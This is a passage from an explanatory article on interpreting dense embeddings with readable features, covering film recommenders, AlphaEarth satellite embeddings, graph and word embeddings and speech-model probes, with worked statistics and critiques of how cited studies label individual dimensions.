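# Explaining dense embeddings with human-readable features, and when such explanations are spurious or partial

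## What a dense embedding is and what it means to explain one

A dense embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an input, such as a text, an image, a sound recording, a place or a customer. "Dense" means that nearly all the numbers are non-zero. Every input to the same model gets a list of the same length, but the length varies between models. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists satellite and location embeddings with between 4 and 8,192 numbers. Inputs that the model treats alike get similar lists, so an embedding can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an engineer with an embedding of songs, who would hope to find "Whole Lotta Love" closer to "Stairway to Heaven" than to "Let It Go".

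Embeddings are appealing in practice because they can be reused. A large model does the heavy computation once, and other people then train small models on its output, which takes much less. Any model that takes an embedding as input, such as a classifier, a search engine's ranker or a recommender, is called a downstream model. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model, compresses a year of satellite and other measurements for each ten-metre square of land into 64 numbers. In *AlphaEarth Foundations*, Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) mapped crops, tree types and land use by fitting very simple models to those numbers, with at most 300 labelled examples of each class.

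In a table of hospital patients, the columns have headings such as "age" and "blood pressure", so anyone can look up what a value of 70 means. The 64 columns in a table of AlphaEarth embeddings have no such headings. Explaining an embedding means describing what its numbers record in terms of quantities people already understand.

### Where the numbers come from

A film recommender shows the whole process on a small scale. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe a method that became popular through the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The model gives each film $i$ a vector (a list of numbers) $q_i$ and each user $u$ a vector $p_u$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. It predicts a rating as

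$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^\top p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far the film runs above or below that average, and $b_u$ is how generous or harsh the user is. The last term is the dot product: multiply the film's first number by the user's first number, the second by the second and so on, then add up the products.

In Koren and colleagues' example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical user, rates 0.3 below average. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars before the vectors are included. Suppose (these values are invented) that the vectors have two entries each, (0.5, −1.0) for *Titanic* and (0.4, 0.6) for Joe. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.2 and −0.6, which add up to −0.4, so the prediction drops to 3.5 stars.

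The film's vector is its embedding, and the multiply-and-add step is about the simplest possible downstream model. Each entry in the vector is a dimension, and a weighted sum of dimensions is a direction. Joe's vector defines the direction 0.4 times the first dimension plus 0.6 times the second. Other users have different weights, so the same film embedding is the input to thousands of slightly different downstream models, one per user.

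Training produces both sets of vectors from the known ratings alone. The algorithm starts from arbitrary values, predicts one of the known ratings, and subtracts the prediction from the true rating. It then adjusts the film's and the user's numbers slightly to shrink the error, and moves on to the next rating. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large numbers in the vectors, which keeps the model from memorising the few ratings it has.

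### Why the numbers have no names

That procedure doesn't use genre, cast or director. The designer chooses the number of dimensions but, as *Recommender Systems* (2023) points out, doesn't need to decide what they represent. Training keeps a dimension if it helps predict ratings, whether or not it matches anything a film critic would recognise. According to Koren and colleagues, some dimensions may track comedy against drama or the amount of action, others may track something vaguer such as quirkiness, and some may be "completely uninterpretable". The dimensions also aren't unique, since rotating the film and user coordinates together leaves every predicted rating the same.

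People can inspect the dimensions afterwards and name them. When Koren and colleagues plotted the Netflix films on the first two dimensions, the first ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones such as *Armageddon*. Rafalab's *Latent Factor Models*, a textbook chapter, does the same with MovieLens, another collection of film ratings. In that plot, *Armageddon* and other Hollywood blockbusters are at one end of the first dimension, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Dr. Strangelove* are at the other. These labels are plausible, but each label in the textbook is based on the five most extreme films at either end, so it is a hypothesis about the thousands of films in between.

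Satellite embeddings raise the same difficulty, and we have less intuition to help us interpret them. Training pushes AlphaEarth's 64 numbers to carry enough information to reproduce the readings of many sensors over the year, to spread evenly over the available space, and to align with text about the same places. None of these goals assigns a dimension to forests or rainfall. Google, which distributes the data, labels the dimensions A00 to A63 and tells users to use all of them together because they are "not independently interpretable".

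### Readable features and surrogates

A readable feature is a quantity with a meaning that people can state and check without the model. Examples include rainfall, elevation, the pitch of a voice, a word's part of speech and a film's genre. People can measure the rainfall at a place with a rain gauge, for instance, even if no one has computed an embedding for that place.

Given enough readable features, one can try to approximate the embedding from them. Such an approximation is called a surrogate. For a film, a formula could compute an approximate film vector from genre, year and cast. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach, then puts the approximations back into the recommender. A surrogate can also approximate a downstream model, for instance with a formula that computes Joe's predicted ratings from genre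 and cast. Text embeddings can be treated similarly. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025) starts from document embeddings, builds a set of interpretable features such as topics, and measures the linear relationships between the two.

The remainder is the embedding minus the surrogate's reconstruction of it. Each input's remainder is a vector, so people can study it, map it or feed it to a downstream model. Measuring its size takes a little statistics.

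### Variance, regression and R²

For example, four films might have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on one dimension of a film embedding. Their mean is 5. The values differ from the mean by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the squares of these differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9. The squares add up to 20, which is the total variation. Dividing this by the number of films gives the variance, here 5. If all films had the same value on a dimension, its variance would be zero and it could not help anyone tell them apart.

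Suppose the first two films are dramas and the last two comedies. Linear regression predicts a quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of features, with the constant and the weights chosen to make the squared errors as small as possible. Say that a regression on some other films, with "comedy" coded as 1 and "drama" as 0, came out as

$$\text{predicted value} = 3 + 4 \times \text{comedy}.$$

For the four films it gives 3, 3, 7 and 7. The errors are −1, 1, −1 and 1, and their squares sum to 4. R² is one minus the squared error over the total variation:

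$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4}{20} = 0.8.$$

So genre alone accounts for 80% of the variation in this dimension, and the four errors account for the rest. Within each genre, one film lies below the prediction and one above it, and knowing whether a film is a comedy doesn't explain why.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). In simulated ratings by 120 users, Rafalab finds a correlation of 0.67 between *The Godfather* and its sequel and −0.73 between *The Godfather* and *You've Got Mail*. When a regression has one feature and its line is the best fit to the data at hand, R² equals the squared correlation. This holds for the four films, where the correlation between "comedy" and the dimension is about 0.89.

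The four films are held-out data because they were not used to fit the regression. A regression with as many features as films can match its training films exactly, with an R² of 1, even if the features are random numbers. Researchers therefore fit on one part of the data and score on the rest. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech models, fitted on 80% of about 230,000 short stretches of speech and scored on the other 20%. It reports the share left over, 1 − R², as "unexplained variance".

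On held-out data R² can fall below zero, which means the predictions are worse than guessing the mean every time. If the training films had been unrepresentative and the regression had learned 7 for dramas and 3 for comedies, the squared errors on the four films would sum to 68 and R² would be −2.4. When Brown and colleagues compared methods for estimating evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants give off) across the western United States, most of the older methods had a negative R².

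The simplest way to score a surrogate for an embedding is to add up its squared errors over all dimensions and divide by the embedding's total variation over all dimensions. One minus that ratio, computed on held-out data, is the surrogate's recovery, which is the share of the embedding's variation that it reproduces.

*NeurEO* (van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis, 2026) predicted AlphaEarth embeddings for 100 places in the United Kingdom from ten readable features: nine kinds of land cover and elevation. The features explained 46% of the variance on average. The paper describes no held-out split, so this figure measures fit and only approximates recovery. Memorisation is probably a minor worry with ten features and about 1.6 million pixels, although neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the amount of independent data is much smaller. The result doesn't show whether the same weights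 would work in another country, such as Morocco.

### Principal components and a running example

Variance can also describe an embedding without using readable features. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the inputs vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The squares of each direction's weights must sum to one, since larger weights would otherwise inflate the variance. The resulting components are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the embedding's total variance.

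Rafalab's simulated ratings cover six films. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation and the second for 18%, while each of the other four accounts for between 2.5% and 4%. The first has positive weights on the mob films and negative weights on the romances. The second separates films with Al Pacino from films without him. As with the film vectors, these labels come from a person who knows the films, because the analysis produces only weights and variances.

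An invented embedding with three dimensions makes the arithmetic of explanation easy to follow. Call the dimensions $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Each has mean zero, no two are correlated, and their variances are

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_1) = 80, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(z_2) = 15, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(z_3) = 5.$$

The variances sum to 100, so each one is also a percentage of the total. Because the dimensions are uncorrelated and their variances all differ, they are already the principal components, and no variation counts twice. The set-up does not specify which readable features match which dimensions, or what any downstream model does with them.

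### Two questions

Explaining an embedding can mean describing what it contains or describing which parts of it a downstream model depends on. These can be very different. A downstream model might depend entirely on $z_3$, which holds 5% of the variation, and ignore $z_1$, which holds 80%. Similarly, in the recommender, if the first entry of a user's vector is zero, the films' first dimension has no effect on that user's ratings, however widely the films differ on it.

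Privacy auditors mostly need an answer to the first question. Shen and colleagues give speaker identity as an example of sensitive information that a speech model may store. Even if the current downstream model doesn't use the speaker's identity, anyone who holds the embeddings can train another model that does.

Scientists who work with ready-made embeddings have a similar concern. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, observe that good accuracy on a task shows that a model can get the answer out of the embedding, but not what the embedding represents or which part of it does so. An ecologist choosing between two products cannot tell from an accuracy table whether either one captures small fires. Maps with similar accuracy can also differ greatly. El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability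 of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, mapped Moroccan farmland from three sets of inputs, one of them AlphaEarth. Overall accuracy was 0.85 or 0.86 each time, yet the share of land mapped as trees ranged from about 15% with plain satellite reflectance to about 30% with the embeddings.

The second question is the one that matters to someone who receives a recommendation. Datta and colleagues phrase it as "why were you given this recommendation?", and a full description of the film's vector would be a poor answer if most of it did not affect that user's rating. Users of search engines built on text embeddings may likewise want to know why one document came up and another did not. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, add that operators in sensitive fields may have to justify such results, perhaps even in a legal setting.

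## Whether a single dimension has a meaning

The simplest explanation of an embedding would name what each dimension measures, such as rainfall or temperature. Older text systems came close to this because they described a document by features such as its words and their counts, so each dimension had a name from the start (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*). With dense embeddings, people have to find the names afterwards, and they can attach a name to a single dimension, a direction or a subspace.

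A subspace is everything that several directions span, such as the plane spanned by two directions. Someone who labels a subspace might claim that two dimensions jointly encode a film's genre and age, without claiming that either dimension encodes either feature on its own. A claim about a single dimension is the strongest of these, because it is true only if one of the model's own axes lines up with the feature.

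### Why the fit does not pick out axes

In the film recommender, nothing makes the axes line up with anything. Put the users' vectors into a table $U$ with one row per user, and the film vectors into a table $V$ with one row per film. The part of the ratings that comes from the vectors is $R = UV^\top$, which holds the dot product of every user with every film. Now take any invertible matrix $A$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $A^{-1}$, can undo. Then

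$$(UA)(VA^{-\top})^\top = UAA^{-1}V^\top = UV^\top,$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse with its rows and columns swapped. The new tables fit every rating exactly as well as the old ones, even though the numbers in them are different.

For example, *Titanic* had the invented vector (0.5, −1.0) and Joe had (0.4, 0.6), with a dot product of −0.4. Rotating both vectors by about 53 degrees gives (1.1, −0.2) and (−0.24, 0.68), whose dot product is −0.264 − 0.136 = −0.4. On the first dimension, *Titanic*'s value has risen from 0.5 to 1.1 and Joe's has changed sign, but the prediction is the same.

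The penalty on large numbers rules out some of the alternatives. Doubling the film's first number and halving Joe's also keeps the dot product at −0.4, but it raises the sum of the squared entries from 1.77 to 2.40, which increases the penalty. Rotations don't change the length of any vector, so they leave the penalty unchanged. Principal component analysis gives a single set of axes if the variances differ, but it selects them by variance, not by meaning.

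### Two features at 45 degrees

Suppose an embedding of places holds two independent features, warmth $a$ and wetness $b$, each with mean zero and variance one. The model happens to output them rotated by 45 degrees:

$$x_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The correlation between warmth and $x_1$ is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, so $x_1$ alone predicts warmth with an R² of 0.5. The other three pairings of a feature with a dimension give the same figures, except that one correlation is negative. A dictionary would have to describe both dimensions as half warmth and half wetness. But the two dimensions together recover both features with an R² of 1, because $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ equals $a$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ equals $b$.

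The effect is stronger with more dimensions. If 64 independent features are spread evenly over 64 dimensions, the correlation between any feature and any dimension is 0.125 in size, and every single-dimension R² is below 2%. Someone checking the dimensions one at a time would conclude that the embedding holds almost nothing, even though it encodes all 64 features perfectly.

### A dictionary for AlphaEarth

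In *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, Rahman (2026) tried to identify what each of AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions represents. The study used about 12.1 million embeddings from a grid of points 2.75 km apart across the continental United States, for each year from 2017 to 2023. Each embedding was paired with 26 environmental variables, such as rainfall, elevation, tree cover and population density.

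Rahman matched dimensions to variables in three ways. Rank correlation compares how the places rank on a dimension with how they rank on a variable. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicts one variable from all 64 dimensions, and shuffling one dimension's values shows how much the prediction relied on it. A transformer, a type of neural network, predicts all 26 variables at once, and Rahman measured how sensitive each prediction was to each dimension.

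Dimension A57 has a rank correlation of +0.78 with rainfall, +0.76 with leaf area, +0.74 with dew point and −0.70 with elevation. These variables tend to vary together across the United States, so "rainfall" fits A57 only slightly better than the other labels would. Of the 64 dimensions, six have a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one variable, and 30 have none above 0.5.

The three methods mostly assign different labels to the same dimension. Rank correlation and the random forest picked the same variable for 11 of the 64 dimensions, which is better than the two or three matches expected from choosing evenly at random among 26 labels. No dimension got the same label from all three methods, yet the paper's abstract reports that the strongest relationships converge across all three.

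Rahman also checked whether each dimension's correlations with the 26 variables were stable over time. The profiles of these correlations from different years correlate at 0.963 on average. This is reassuring about the embeddings but is weak evidence for the labels. American climate and terrain hardly changed across the seven years, so any fixed weighted sum of the dimensions would probably be about as stable. Rahman then built a question-answering system on the dictionary, and language models acting as judges gave its answers an average of 3.74 out of 5. These scores don't test the labels, because the system also receives measured values such as rainfall and temperature for each place, and the judges' instructions defined scientific accuracy as agreement with the dictionary.

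El Moussaoui and colleagues ran a similar analysis on Moroccan farmland. They summarised three years of satellite readings for each field as 272 variables, such as average greenness and the time of peak greenness, and predicted each one from all 64 dimensions. For 32 variables that are averages over time (two others were excluded for numerical problems), the median R² on held-out fields was 0.89, and a linear regression beat a random forest for 30 of them. For the timing of peaks, the median was only 0.20. The paper doesn't mention separating the held-out fields geographically from the training fields. Neighbouring fields resemble each other, so the scores might be lower in a new district.

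The table compares what one dimension and all 64 can do in the two studies.

| Place | Feature | Dimension | Rank correlation | Squared | R² from all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Annual rainfall | A57 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| United States | Daytime surface temperature | A40 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| United States | Mean air temperature | A50 | −0.70 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| United States | Tree cover | A26 | −0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
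| Morocco | Greenness (Landsat) | A49 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Morocco | Vegetation moisture (Landsat) | A38 | −0.72 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Morocco | Short-wave infrared (Sentinel-2) | A30 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

This comparison is rough, because a squared rank correlation isn't quite the same measure as R² and the American figures come from random forests, which can also use curved relationships. But the gap is large, with one dimension typically accounting for about half of a feature's variation and the whole embedding for nearly all of it, much as in the 45-degree example.

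El Moussaoui and colleagues call the single-dimension correlations statistical associations, and warn that recovering a feature well from the whole embedding doesn't give any one dimension a physical meaning. Their abstract is less careful and pairs particular dimensions with particular features, but the warning fits their numbers better.

The two studies also link vegetation greenness to different dimensions of the same model. Rahman links it to A48, whereas on the Moroccan fields it correlates most with A49. A correlation depends on which places are sampled, and irrigated fields in a dry country differ greatly from the whole United States. At best, then, such labels hold for a dimension only within a region.

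A single dimension can also respond to largely unrelated features. Van der Plas and colleagues averaged the land-cover maps around each pixel, weighting each map by the pixel's value on a given dimension. In their British data, one dimension is high over water and also differs between the northern and southern edges of woodland, so any short name for it would be incomplete.

### What rotation can and cannot change

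Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, supply a number that helps to judge the dictionary. In the same American data, the first principal component, which mostly follows moisture and vegetation, has 17.6% of the variance. Let $\lambda$ be the component's variance, $w_j$ its weight on dimension $j$, and $v_j$ the variance of that dimension. The squared correlation between the dimension and the component is $w_j^2\lambda/v_j$. Weighting each squared correlation by the dimension's variance and adding them up gives

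$$\sum_j v_j \cdot \frac{w_j^2\lambda}{v_j} = \lambda \sum_j w_j^2 = \lambda,$$

because the squares of the weights sum to one. As a share of the total variance this is 17.6%, whichever way the axes are rotated. A typical dimension therefore correlates with this component at about 0.42 (the square root of 0.176), even if the axes are arbitrary.

Rotation can change how unevenly the correlation is spread across dimensions. If the axes were meaningful, a few dimensions would have very high correlations and many would have correlations near zero. In Rahman's results, 62 of the 64 dimensions correlate above 0.3 with some variable, roughly as one would expect from arbitrary axes. The six dimensions above 0.7 are more interesting, but they would need to be compared with rotated versions of the same embedding.

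Effective dimensionality is a related measure. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$-th principal component, it is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Effective dimensionality equals the number of dimensions when all components have the same variance and falls to 1 when one component has all the variance. For the invented embedding with variances 80, 15 and 5, it is 10,000 / 6,650, or about 1.5. Van der Plas and colleagues found that AlphaEarth's effective dimensionality stayed below 10 in small patches of British countryside and grew as they added more places. Rahman and colleagues found 13.3 for the continental United States.

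These figures show that the 64 dimensions overlap a lot, but not that the embedding has 10 or 13 meanings, because low-variance dimensions such as $z_3$ contribute little to $D$ even when a downstream model depends on them. Rotating the embedding also leaves $D$ unchanged, so $D$ can't be used to decide which axes to name.

Naming directions instead of dimensions avoids the problem of arbitrary axes, but a direction may not keep its meaning everywhere. Rahman and colleagues fitted linear regressions for features such as rainfall and elevation, once for the whole country and once around each of 500 locations, using the 100 embeddings most similar to that location's. The cosine between the local and national directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.14 for rainfall and 0.36 for elevation. Random directions would average about 0.10.

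One possible explanation is that the embedding space is curved, so the direction for "wetter" differs between Oregon and Kansas. Another, which the paper also raises, is that rainfall correlates with different things in different places, and a local regression picks up those local patterns. Noise must play some part too, since 100 points are barely enough to determine 64 weights. In each case, a dimension's label, if based on national data, is a poor guide to local differences. The paper cautions that a dimension it labels "temperature" is not a clean proxy for temperature.

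### The Explain matrix

The AlphaEarth studies at least compare a dimension with a feature across many places. A method for graphs skips this step. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by the emails they exchange, and a node embedding gives each node a vector. *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings* (Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad, 2024) concludes that readable features can explain each dimension. It uses seven features, each scaled between 0 and 1, including a node's number of neighbours (its degree) and how often those neighbours are joined to each other (its clustering).

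For a node with embedding $y$ and feature values $f$, their "Explain matrix" is

$$E = \frac{y f^\top}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the node's value on dimension $i$ times its value for feature $j$, divided by the lengths of both vectors. The paper treats this entry as a measure of how much feature $j$ defines dimension $i$.

Suppose a node has the embedding (3, 4), a degree value of 0.6 and a clustering value of 0.8. The vectors have lengths 5 and 1, so

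$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Clustering has the larger entry in both rows only because 0.8 is larger than 0.6. The bottom row is the top row times 4/3. The outer product of two nonzero vectors always has rank one, which means its rows are all multiples of one row. Every dimension of a node therefore gets the same explanation, up to a scale factor. Replacing the features with seven random numbers would produce the same structure.

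Testing whether a dimension rises with degree requires comparing many nodes. Subtracting the averages from $y$ and $f$ and then averaging the products over all nodes would give covariances, which measure this relationship. Shafi and colleagues instead compute a separate matrix for each node, which can't show the relationship on its own.

The paper scores the matrices by their nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the strengths of the rank-one pieces that add up to it), and treats lower as better. Under the printed formula, each matrix has only one piece, and dividing by the lengths makes its strength exactly 1, so the norm should always be 1. But for one embedding method on an email network, the paper reports a norm of about 8, which drops to about 1.6 after the training is modified. It concludes that two rank-one matrices can now approximate what previously took eight.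 This can't be right, because the matrices have seven columns and so never need more than seven.

Rescaling might explain the numbers. The paper mentions normalising the matrix to a range of 0 to 1 but doesn't show the calculation. Adding a constant to every entry raises the rank to two at most, but it can make the nuclear norm much larger. With 128 dimensions and seven features, a matrix whose entries all equal $c$ has a nuclear norm of about $30c$, so entries of 0.27 would give a norm of about 8. If rescaling is the cause, the score mostly reflects how far the typical entry lies above the smallest one.

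The modified training, called XM, adds two penalties, one on the size of the entries in $E$ and one on the products of its rows. Under the printed formula, the product of rows $i$ and $j$ is $y_i y_j/\lVert y\rVert^2$, so the features cancel out of the second penalty. In the first, the features only affect how much each node counts. Both penalties therefore favour embeddings in which each node has few large entries, and neither ties a particular dimension to degree or clustering. Accuracy at predicting which nodes are joined stayed within 2% of the original methods on average. This is decent evidence that node embeddings can be made sparser with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain what the dimensions mean.

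*DINE* (Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) tests whether each dimension of a graph embedding matches one of the graph's communities. It measures how much each dimension contributes to predicting each edge, then compares the edges that the dimension helps to predict with the communities. One test graph has 80 nodes in eight tightly knit groups, and was embedded in eight dimensions with DeepWalk, a widely used method. Each group could have had its own dimension, but most dimensions matched no single group. This is unsurprising if pairs of nodes are scored by dot products, because rotating the embedding doesn't change them. To fix this, *DINE* computes a new, sparse embedding from the old one, and the new dimensions match the groups better.

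### Rotating the axes on purpose

Since rotations do no harm, one can choose a rotation that makes an axis readable. Researchers did this for word embeddings in the 2010s. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, describe Densifier, a 2016 method by Rothe and colleagues. It starts from words that people have labelled, for instance as positive or negative, and finds a direction $q$ of length one along which words with different labels are far apart and words with the same label are close together. Dufter and Schütze's own version squares the distances, so that the problem becomes maximising

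$$q^\top\Big(\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different}} d\,d^\top - \alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same}} d\,d^\top\Big)\,q,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the vectors of two words and the two $\alpha$s set how much each group of pairs counts. The answer is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, which a computer can find directly. A rotation then makes $q$ the first axis and preserves all distances between words.

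The new axes worked moderately well when Dufter and Schütze used them to rank unseen words by sentiment or concreteness in eight tests. Rank agreement with human labels, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.58 for both methods, compared with 0.62 for the direction found by a simple linear classifier. They also built a gender axis and deleted it. The largest amount by which an occupation word was more similar to "woman" than to "man" fell from 0.23 to 0.11, so much of the gender information lay outside that one axis.

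POLAR, a method from 2020, replaces the axes with scales between opposites, such as hot and cold. These scales aren't generally at right angles, so unlike a rotation, the change can distort distances. Both methods take the names of their axes from word lists that people supply. Neither gives a meaning to the model's original dimensions, and after Densifier puts sentiment on the first axis, the remaining axes are as arbitrary as before.

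### When training favours particular axes

The rotation argument only works if nothing in training depends on the axes. A penalty on the sum of absolute values, for example, does depend on them. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, but the sum rises from 1 to 1.41. The penalty therefore pushes training toward axes on which most entries are near zero.

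Functions that act on one number at a time have a similar effect. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero in their inner layers, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector 45 degrees clockwise first gives (0, −1.41), which the same function turns into (0, 0). The individual numbers in such a layer, called neurons, are therefore not interchangeable with other directions.

This doesn't necessarily apply to the embeddings a model outputs. A model often computes its output embedding as a final set of weighted sums, with no entry-by-entry function afterwards, and people then compare the embeddings by dot products or distances. Rotating those final weights would rotate every embedding and leave all the comparisons unchanged, as with the films. Rotation also wouldn't affect AlphaEarth's goal of spreading embeddings evenly over the available space. AlphaEarth's other goals, reproducing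 sensor readings and matching text, involve further computation, which could probably be adjusted to compensate for a rotation.

Rahman takes the opposite view of AlphaEarth, arguing that training has organised the space along physically coherent axes. The evidence is that the dimensions fall into clusters that correlate with similar variables, such as temperature or vegetation. These clusters show that some dimensions carry overlapping information. To show that the axes themselves are special, Rahman would need to rotate the embeddings at random, repeat the analysis, and find weaker clusters and fewer high correlations. Rahman doesn't report this test, though it would be easy to run on the existing data, so A57 may be no more special than many other directions in the same space.

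## Predicting features from embeddings and embeddings from features

Single dimensions rarely have a meaning of their own, so most studies relate readable features to the whole embedding. They can do this in two directions. El Moussaoui and colleagues predicted the greenness of Moroccan fields from all 64 AlphaEarth dimensions, while Van der Plas and colleagues predicted the embedding from land cover and elevation. The two directions can lead to very different conclusions about the same embedding.

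### Decoding and encoding probes

A decoding probe is a model trained to predict a readable feature from the embedding, while an encoding probe is trained to predict the embedding from readable features. Both names come from neuroscience, where recorded brain activity takes the place of the embedding. In research on language models, "probe" on its own usually means a decoding probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties of words from their embeddings.

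If a decoding probe does well on held-out data, the embedding contains information about the feature in a form that the probe can extract. This conclusion holds only for the kind of data tested. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a linear decoder could tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog using signals from the retina, because any two images differ there. The decoder would have to succeed on new cats and dogs to show that the signals separate the two categories in general. Success also doesn't show that any downstream model uses the information. Failure is harder to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

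The weights of a decoding probe don't reliably show which dimensions contain information about a feature. Suppose one dimension is $x_1 = f + n$ and another is $x_2 = n$, where $f$ is the feature and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best decoder is $x_1 - x_2$, which gives both dimensions weights of equal magnitude even though $x_2$ is unrelated to $f$. An encoding probe, which predicts each dimension from $f$, gives $f$ a weight of zero when predicting $x_2$.

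If an encoding probe does well, the features predict much of the embedding's variation, but the model may not compute those features. Temperature and dew point (a measure of moisture in the air) predict an embedding exactly as well as their sum and difference do, because either pair can be calculated from the other. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the "feature fallacy" of treating a good fit as confirmation of the particular features chosen.

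### Perfect decoding from 5% of the variance

The invented embedding with variances of 80, 15 and 5 shows how much the two probes' scores can differ. Suppose the inputs are sound recordings, $z_3$ is pitch on some scale, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are unrelated to pitch. A decoding probe predicts pitch with an R² of 1. An encoding probe that uses pitch predicts $z_3$ perfectly and the other dimensions not at all, so its recovery is only 5%.

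Suppose loudness has a correlation of 0.6 with $z_1$ and none with the other two. Its decoding R² is 0.36, much lower than pitch's. Its recovery is 0.36 × 80%, or about 29%, nearly six times pitch's.

In general, let $r_j$ be a feature's correlation with dimension $j$, and $v_j$ the variance of that dimension. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and both probes are linear,

$$R^2_{\text{decoding}} = \sum_j r_j^2, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{\sum_j v_j r_j^2}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

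Both scores use the same correlations, but recovery weights them by variance. A feature that decodes well but recovers little of the embedding must therefore lie mostly in low-variance directions.

This also happens in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to report the value of a single input, and another whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on held-out lists. The researchers then used an encoding probe, predicting the last inner layer from each feature in turn. In an example from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature (the single input) explains over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one (the odd sum) only about 5%.

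The two features matter equally to what the network does, since each determines one output. Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. So a feature's share of the variance partly reflects when the network learned it, and is a poor measure of the feature's importance.

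### Speakers and speech sounds in wav2vec2

Shen and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on wav2vec2, a speech model from 2020, and BERT, a text model from 2018. The base version of wav2vec2 has 12 layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every short frame of audio. A linear decoding probe identified the speaker best at layer 12, with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes). It identified phones (individual speech sounds) best at layer 9, with 70.3%.

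The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so their percentages aren't on a common scale and don't show that speaker identity plays a larger part in the model than phones do. An encoding probe puts features on a common scale by scoring each one by how much it helps to predict the same vectors. Shen and colleagues built their encoding probe from five sets of features.

| Feature set | Contents |
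|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The probability of each phone at that moment |
| Speaker | One column per speaker, with a 1 for the person talking |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical role, depth in the sentence's syntax tree, position in the sentence, sentence length |
| Lexicon | A 100-number fastText embedding of the word |

The lexicon set is itself a dense embedding, so its columns can't be interpreted individually, but the set as a whole represents which word is being spoken.

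The probe is a ridge regression. If $Z$ is the table of model vectors and $F$ the table of features, it chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Z - FW\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the fit more stable when features overlap. Shen and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\alpha$ by cross-validation from nine values between 0.001 and 100,000.

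The roughly 230,000 speech samples are single frames, up to 15 from each utterance, with silence left out. The text data has up to 10 word pieces per utterance, for a total of about 180,000 pairs of features and vectors. Every speaker appears in both the training and the test data. This is necessary for the speaker set because the probe can't learn a weight for a speaker who is missing from the training data. Repeating the sampling with ten other random seeds barely changed the results.

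To measure what a set of features contributes, they removed it, refitted the regression and recorded how much the unexplained variance (1 − R²) rose. In the base model, it rose more at every layer when they removed the acoustic or phonetic features than when they removed speaker identity. Speaker identity is thus easier to decode than phones but contributes less to the reconstruction. The order was the same in a version of wav2vec2 tuned for speech recognition, where speaker identity contributed even less.

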